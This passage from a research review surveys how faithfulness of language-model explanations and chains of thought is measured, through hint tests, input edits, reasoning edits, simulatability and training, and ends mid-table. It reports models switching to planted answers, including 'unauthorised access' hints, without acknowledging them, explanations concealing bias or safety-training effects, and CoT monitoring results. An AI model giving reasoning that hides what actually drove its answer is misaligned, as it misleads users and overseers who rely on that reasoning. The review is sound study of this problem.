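(40 × 855 − 60 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 85 × 915) = 0.38

The yes-or-no test uses only the rate for decisive words. The copied text and the detailed explanations both score 90% on it, and the brief explanations score 40%.

The correlation is flawed in a different way because it depends on how many of the insertions are decisive. If 500 of the 1,000 changed the answer, the detailed style would score 0.61 and the brief one 0.42. If only 10 did, the detailed style would score 0.13 and the brief one 0.15, even though neither style's rates of mention had changed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found this effect with real models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model,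 and the correlation was higher for its concise explanations. They proposed a score that depends only on the two rates of mention and combines results from prompts that ask for shorter and longer explanations.

That study covered 75 models, and the larger models in each family generally got better scores. Siegel and colleagues caution that the study used ordinary commonsense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the plausible ones. Even on these tasks, large models failed on some inputs. Inserting "greyish" before "building" in one input moved a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 99.8% confidence in neutral to 93.8% in entailment, and the new explanation didn't mention the word.

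### Changing a whole concept

Explanations often refer to concepts, such as a person's age or experience, rather than to particular words, so Matton and colleagues test these. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites the question with one concept removed or swapped between the people described. The model under study answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect measures how far the distribution of answers moves, with 0 meaning no change. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and the share of explanations that present it as an influence.

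One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: credited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
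| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the prompt left out their wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth apparently made the model more cautious, probably because of its safety training, but its explanations didn't include this.

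On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty is too large to rank them. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety measures, while GPT-3.5's more often hid social bias, which is arguably worse. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, Claude's treatment recommendation depended most on the patient's mental state on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned this and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

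The method can test only the concepts that GPT-4o lists, and it can underestimate the influence of concepts that carry the same information. If a patient's symptoms already imply a test result, removing either one alone may barely change the answer, even though the model relies on both.

### Planting a hint

Another way to learn what influenced an answer is to introduce an influence deliberately. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by making the same option correct in every solved example. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this method roughly holds the written reasoning constant while the bias varies, so the reasoning cannot be the only thing that determines the answer.

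In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests with six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of thought before answering. The models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases across the five kinds of hint that consisted of text.

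Young scored these cases with two methods. The first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer.

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search first | Claude alone |
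|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The largest gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose the reasoning reads, "The professor says B, but I'll work it out myself," and then arrives at B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance might not. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that only the phrase search found an acknowledgement in 883 of the cases with a professor, while only the judge found one in two cases. The choice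 of scorer also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first to seventh. Young did not compare either scorer with human labels, so the results don't show which is more accurate.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt only required them to select one answer, not to justify it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

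Hint tests cover only cases where the answer changes. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The cue may have had no influence, or it may have lowered the model's confidence without changing the answer. The tests also become less informative when models stop following hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in its prompts much less often than earlier models, although the post itself is more optimistic about the method, as its title indicates.

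Real influences can come from sources other than a sentence in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political or ethical preferences. The evidence was either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, and came either in the user's message or through a tool. For the answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

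All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Looking for a stated decision is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the evidence, but the stated decision may still not have caused the answer. Gema and colleagues also measured how often, among all cases with such evidence, the answer followed the preference without the reasoning stating a decision to do so. This happened more often with the tool for every model, and telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points.

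### Editing the reasoning itself

If a chain of thought determines the answer, damaging it should change the answer. Suppose a model writes "8 × 2 = 16, and 16 + 7 = 23". If someone changes the 16 to 18 in both places and the model still answers 23, it probably did not rely on the written steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it, or paraphrased it. They found that the influence of the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

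Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used one of these tests, which replaces the whole chain of thought with "...", on newer models that had followed a hint without mentioning it. For three models with three to eight billion parameters, this changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. For two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the maximum was 72%. But when the hint stated the answer in the question's metadata, the larger models' answers almost never changed, except for Qwen's on one dataset. Where the answer stayed the same, the model could evidently get it from the hint without the reasoning.

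An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because it may be able to reach the same answer in two ways. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because three dots are an unusual substitute for a paragraph of reasoning, which raises the same objection as deleting words from an input.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried a test that edits the model's weights instead of the text. They trained the model to forget one reasoning step, then checked whether it gave a different answer when responding without a chain of thought. For the smallest Llama model, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases they could test. Gemma-3-4b showed the opposite pattern, with more changes in the first test and fewer in this one. The first test concerns the text the model reads while answering, whereas this one concerns what is stored in its weights.

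### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also make the edit itself. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes prompts for such a test. The model first answers a question about a paragraph, here a written explanation. It then edits the paragraph so that a different answer becomes correct, changing as little as possible. Finally, it answers the question again from the edited paragraph. If the answer doesn't change as intended, the model mispredicted its own behaviour.

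A successful edit may still explain little. Suppose a model labels "The man is sleeping" a contradiction of a premise about a man inspecting a uniform, and someone asks it for an edit that makes the answer entailment. Replacing the whole hypothesis with "A man is inspecting a uniform" would work, but it wouldn't show which word had mattered. Replacing "sleeping" with "awake" would be more informative, provided that the model then answers entailment. The size of the edit therefore matters too, and Mayne and colleagues measured it in a 2025 study of edits that models wrote themselves. Even a small, successful edit shows only that the model can predict its answer to a similar input, which it could do without information about how it reached the original answer.

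In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), the experimenter makes the edit instead. The candidates are possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. The model chooses one, names another it ruled out, and states what is missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then adds the missing fact and asks the model again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one of them, and its rationale was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect, and neither sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added it to the profile of a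 film that the model had not mentioned. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the choice, although it was a bad reason because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question.

The results were mixed. The test with three models and four options per question had 387 questions. When only one of the two sentences made the model choose the rejected candidate, that sentence was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was statistically significant, but not for three other models or for the original three with six options. The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence made the model switch to a candidate more often if the model had named that candidate as rejected than if it had not mentioned it. Some of the switches may therefore come from drawing attention to a strong rival.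 About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile.

### What an unmentioned hint leaves unexplained

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret models, and argues against this. Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the evidence against chain of thought comes from mistaking incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. The hint may be one of the details that a short explanation leaves out.

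They tested this by running models many times on the same question. With the hint about a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b, but below 50% for the two small Llama models. The Gemma result is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its runs would mention it at least once in 16 runs 89% of the time, and a user normally sees one run. For two less conspicuous hints, extra runs made little difference in the small models, as would also happen if mentions were very rare.

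Their other argument is stronger. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given the question x and the chain of thought c. If x_h is the question with the hint, and c_h is the reasoning that the model writes when it receives the hint, then for each question

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

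indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p(x, c) is 0.05. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.20, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

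For the professor hint, the average indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. These chains of thought therefore affected the answers and were not just written to justify them. The language model used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, the results from damaging the reasoning or making the model forget a step still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only cases without any words from the hint.

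A rationale can influence an answer without explaining it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 and uses them in its next calculation. It needs these numbers to get the result, but they don't show the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 before each calculation. It would work just as well, but it would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would mislead anyone who took them literally.

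The professor hint can have a similar result. A model may write an argument for option B that looks sound, then choose B because of it. The argument explains the choice of B, but doesn't show that the model would have argued for another option if the professor had preferred it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks instead whether the reasoning contains enough information to detect behaviour that people care about. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave models maths problems that they could not solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complex that a model could not use them without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

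This standard is looser than the one in the other hint tests. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The reasoning gives a false source for the calculation but meets METR's standard because it shows the steps.

METR also gave the reasoning to a second model, which had to decide whether the first had used a clue. This second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. The detector's practical value depends on how often models use clues. If 100 of 10,000 runs used one, it would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The detector could also succeed without a faithful explanation, because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if the reasoning contains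 no solution.

The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them comply and analysed only clues that they followed reliably. This may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* points out that a model may also ignore a complex clue because it cannot decode it. METR reduced this risk by keeping only clues that a model could solve at least 95% of the time. The post also recommends measuring how often a model follows clues separately from how often it conceals this, because a model that rarely follows them may still hide it when it does.

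METR's argument is most convincing for behaviour that requires many written steps. A model can prefer a woman for a nursing job without writing any steps, so it has no need to mention gender in its reasoning. Gema and colleagues also found that the benefit of reading the reasoning varies. They gave two other models the transcripts and asked them to detect when an answer had adopted the user's preference. Access to the reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, wherever the evidence of the preference came from. It detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the evidence was in the user's message, not when it came through a tool.

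## Testing explanations by predicting the model's other answers

Someone who knows why a model gave one answer should be able to predict some of its other answers. In a simulatability test, an observer (a person or another model) predicts the model's answers with and without its explanations, and the rise in accuracy shows how much the explanations helped. The test doesn't require planting a hint or inserting a word, and it works for highlights as well as free text.

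### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest version, the observer predicts the answer being explained, which is often too easy. The explanation "One cannot inspect a uniform while sleeping" gives away the label "contradiction", whether or not it reflects how the model chose that label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). Using a version of T5 as the observer, they estimated that human explanations leak the answer for about 97% of e-SNLI pairs and about 85% of the questions in a commonsense dataset.

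Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a flaw, because a good explanation usually points to the answer, but they wanted to control for it. Let c(x, e) be 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the input x and the explanation e, and 0 if not. c(x) and c(e) are the same for the input alone and the explanation alone, and an explanation leaks if c(e) = 1. The leakage-adjusted score averages the gain separately for the two kinds of explanation, then gives both averages equal weight:

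LAS = ½ × [mean of c(x, e) − c(x) where c(e) = 1] + ½ × [mean of c(x, e) − c(x) where c(e) = 0]

In this invented example, most explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Observer correct without them | Observer correct with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 80% | 99% | 19 points |
| Not leaking | 100 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

Overall, the observer's accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, but the adjusted score is only (19 − 10) / 2 = 4.5 points because the explanations that do not leak are misleading.

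Hase and colleagues found similar contrasts in real systems, all of them built from T5:

| Source of the explanations | SNLI: accuracy with them | SNLI: adjusted score | Commonsense: accuracy with them | Commonsense: adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that explains without using its label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Model that explains its label | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
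| Model that explains first, then predicts | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model that explains every possible label, then predicts | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

On the commonsense questions, the model that explained its own label gave the observer the highest accuracy but had a negative adjusted score. The model whose label and explanation did not depend on each other had the worst scores.

The adjustment also has weaknesses. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% still determine half of the score. The adjustment also reduces but doesn't eliminate the reward for leakage, since an explanation that only restates the answer earns a full point whenever the observer would otherwise have been wrong. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" earned a full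 point, even though it practically names the option "exhaustion".

T5 is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Three of the researchers played the observer for 600 predictions, and the correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the gain from individual explanations. When crowd workers rated the quality of explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

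### Asking about related questions

Leakage is less of a problem if the observer has to predict the answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If the model answers "no", the explanation was misleading.

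GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. It said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco seldom eat pork. When asked about pork belly, however, it said that this is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible, and most readers would have accepted it.

To test many explanations, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each one. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it did not. The measure is

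precision = (questions on which the model gave the implied answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, while GPT-4's reached 81% when it explained before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.02 or less) with how plausible people found the explanations, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not help people predict its behaviour more accurately.

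Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the observers would have done without the explanations. The model's answer to the original question might already be a good clue to its answers to related ones, so the explanation could contribute little to a precision of 80%.

### The gain as a share of the possible gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this comparison. In both conditions, the observer receives the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, and only the explanation differs. A rise from 95% to 99% accuracy leaves little more to gain, while a rise from 50% to 54% leaves a lot, so they divide the rise by the largest rise possible:

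normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, meaning that errors fell by 30%. The same six-point increase from 50% would be a gain of 12%.

Mayne and colleagues also chose the new questions differently from Chen and colleagues. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues took pairs of similar cases from existing datasets. A typical question gives a patient's age, chest pain and test results, and the model has to predict whether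 the patient has heart disease. The new question describes another patient from the dataset who differs in at most two of these features.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models served as observers, four of which were also among the 18. Explanations helped them predict every one of the 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. These are some of the results, averaged over the observers:

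| Model explained | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

The gain rose steadily with model size among the six Qwen models, but not among the commercial models. The gain can't reach 100% for a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

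Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to expect the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate observer, made this mistake less often even without explanations. Explanations raised its overall accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 10.9 for gpt-oss-20b.

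### Explanations that mislead every observer

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times, and the principle cannot have been its whole reason. Random variation between runs could produce such a reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

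Explanations of moral choices were the least useful, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for explanations of diabetes predictions. For several smaller models, explanations of moral choices made the observers less accurate. Most misleading explanations did not seem to hide a social bias. In the income dataset, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

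### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible text about the question might help an observer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family explained | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
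| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than those from other models for every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The advantage is small, however. Explanations from other models preserved between 88% and 95% of the gain, although those models had no access to the computation they were explaining.

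### People as observers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. They used the same type of yes-or-no question as Chen and colleagues and created follow-up questions in seven ways. In three of these, a different language model wrote the questions freely. The other four each made a specific type of change, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or adding a relevant fact to the question.

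Two language models of different strength acted as judges. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and post-hoc explanations raised it by 31.5. For the stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Writing the explanation before the answer therefore brought no advantage. The weaker judge's gain may be partly an artefact, because the judges could decide that they were unable to infer an answer. On the questions with an added fact, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often declined to answer. Explanations could then have raised its accuracy just by making it answer more often.

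The 28 human participants, who had to guess every time, gained much less from GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy could leave people worse off.

The participants' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Persuasive details could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted from this that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

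The language-model judge made the same prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time, and two observers guessing at random would agree about half the time. Gains measured with models as observers, including those in Mayne and colleagues' study, are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people.

### Checking an answer

Users more often want to know whether an answer is right than what the model would say next. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help users judge this. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A Qwen model had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use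 the verdict or do more research, and could open the two documents the model had relied on.

One group received an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, this explanation quoted a document stating that a turbine on a good site can generate as much energy within three years as it took to build. Another group received an explanation of the model's certainty, which described where the documents supported or contradicted the claim. The control group received only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

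| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Rated helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the restatement, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people used the model's verdicts, whether right or wrong. In the version of the study in Sun's thesis, a separate test of how often people used wrong verdicts found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.307).

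Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. In the control group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received explanations, so some people apparently read an explanation instead of the evidence. Their decisions were not measurably worse. But everyone could open the documents with one click, so the study cannot show whether the documents protected people from misleading explanations. The results also come from only eight claims, but they suggest that how helpful people rate an explanation is a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

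### Word scores against written rationales

Predicting new answers also lets researchers compare highlights with free text on the same scale. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made this comparison for three small open models that answered questions about a passage. GPT-5 mini was the observer and predicted each model's answer to a follow-up question about the same passage. The highlights came from a method that, like LIME, scores parts of the input by changing them. A template then turned the scores into a statement, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring text. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

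| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring word or words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Scores reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Scores for single words did not help the observer, but scores for whole sentences helped far more than the models' own post-hoc explanations. When a language model reworded the scores, they became more fluent but lost most of their benefit. Chains of thought helped most by a wide margin, whereas in Hong and Roth's earlier study they were no better than post-hoc explanations.

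Leakage may account for some of this, because two questions about one passage can overlap and the reasoning for one may nearly answer the other. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought already included the point that only an Office of Western Medicine appeared in the passage, and the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Chains of thought also helped the observer predict other models' answers. Llama's raised the observer's score by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

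Hong and Roth also trained small student models to imitate the answers, with and without the explanations. Chains of thought helped here too, but the benefit of the template-based statements did not reliably carry over. An explanation that helps an observer predict a single answer may therefore do little to teach them how a model behaves in general.

### Good predictions from a false explanation

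An explanation can support accurate predictions without describing how the model works, although Mayne and colleagues treat a normalised gain of 100% as perfect faithfulness. In the earlier example, a classifier answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and the explanation is "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." An observer who believes this will expect "contradiction" whenever the premise describes someone awake and the hypothesis describes that person as sleeping. If 95 of 100 new pairs are like this, and the person in the premise is asleep in the other five, the observer will predict 95 of the answers correctly even though the explanation is false about the classifier.

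If half of the new pairs had premises about sleeping people, the same explanation would score 50%. The score therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as the explanation. The effect was smaller in Hong and Roth's first study, where human participants gained six points on questions with an added fact and lost two on questions written by GPT-3.5. Mayne and colleagues took new questions from real data, which makes the questions realistic but unlikely to expose a shortcut that works on nearly all real cases.

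The results with substituted explanations support the same conclusion. If another model's explanation provides about nine tenths of the benefit, most of the benefit comes from information about the task that any capable model could supply. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations is better evidence of faithfulness, but it has more than one possible source. The model may have some access to how it reached its original answer, or it may have none and use the same general beliefs, for instance that age matters more than cholesterol, both to write the explanation and to answer the new question.

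A failed prediction is often more informative than a successful one. GPT-5.2's reversal shows that its stated rule was at best incomplete, whereas choosing inaction both times would have fit the rule and many other reasons. But a low gain does not prove that explanations are unfaithful, because the observer may already predict the model well without them, or the true reason may apply only to the original question.

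## Training for faithfulness and whether the measures agree

Developers can use a test that detects unfaithful explanations to train a model to write explanations that score better. They can also give the model importance scores for the input words to use in its explanation, or adjust its activations while it writes. Any of these methods can raise the test score without making the explanations more accurate about how the model reached its answers.

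### Word scores as guidance for the writer

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, reasoned that highlights tend to be more faithful than free text, so a model that writes from highlights should explain itself more faithfully. Their framework has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict only the label.
2. Extract highlights from its attention weights. These are single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, and each pair has one member from each part of the input.
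3. Build a graph in which every token of the input is a point and lines join the highlighted tokens.
4. Add a layer that uses this graph to a model that writes both a label and an explanation, and train that model on human explanations.

The added layer mixes the vectors of linked tokens:

new hᵢ = σ(W[hᵢ ; mean of hⱼ over the tokens j linked to i])

Here hᵢ is the vector for token i, the semicolon means joining two vectors end to end, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each number. If a line connects "inspects" and "sleeping", each word's vector gains information about the other before the model writes its explanation.

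Yuan and colleagues used the insertion test, in which an explanation fails if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer. The table compares ordinary training to the best kind of highlight for two model-dataset pairs. The first column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

| Model and dataset | Insertion changed the answer | Explanation failed, among those | Explanation failed, among all inputs |
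|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on e-SNLI, ordinary | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| T5 on e-SNLI, with graph | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| BART on ComVE, ordinary | 77% | 91.1% | 70.5% |
| BART on ComVE, with graph | 66% | 87.9% | 58.3% |

On e-SNLI, the explanations themselves improved. The 12.2-point drop on ComVE is the largest the paper reports, but about ten of those points came from the model changing its answer less often. When an insertion did change the answer, the explanations were nearly as bad as before. The kind of highlight also mattered. With T5 on ComVE, a graph of word pairs raised the overall failure rate from 69.0% to 76.9%.

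The method assumes that the highlights are faithful, but they come from attention weights, whose faithfulness is in dispute. The highlights also describe the label-only model from the first step, but the label being explained comes from another model, which may have reached it differently. The insertion test cannot detect this problem, because it checks only whether the explanation mentions a word. Human raters found less redundant content in the new explanations, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to copy more of the input.

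### Training towards one measure

A more direct approach is to train on a faithfulness score. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* introduces FaithMATE, which does this for one measure at a time and then checks the others. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, and a program keeps the ones with the highest and lowest scores. Training then either imitates the best chain or uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

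−log σ(β[log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here, p(w) and p(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the best and worst chains, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.1. Doubling p(w) and halving p(l) lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

Contextual measures change the text of the chain of thought. FaithMATE trains on four: cutting the chain short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake, and paraphrasing its first part. For the first three, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 scores 0.60. After a paraphrase, the answer should stay the same. The parametric measure changes the weights so that the model forgets one reasoning step at a time, and the score is the share of steps for which this changes the answer. This takes about 20 minutes of computing per question, compared with 0.04 seconds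 for cutting the chain short.

The table shows the average change in each score, in percentage points, on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The averages cover both kinds of training and three models with four to eight billion parameters.

| Trained on | Cut short | Dots | Mistake | Paraphrase | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 2.9 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
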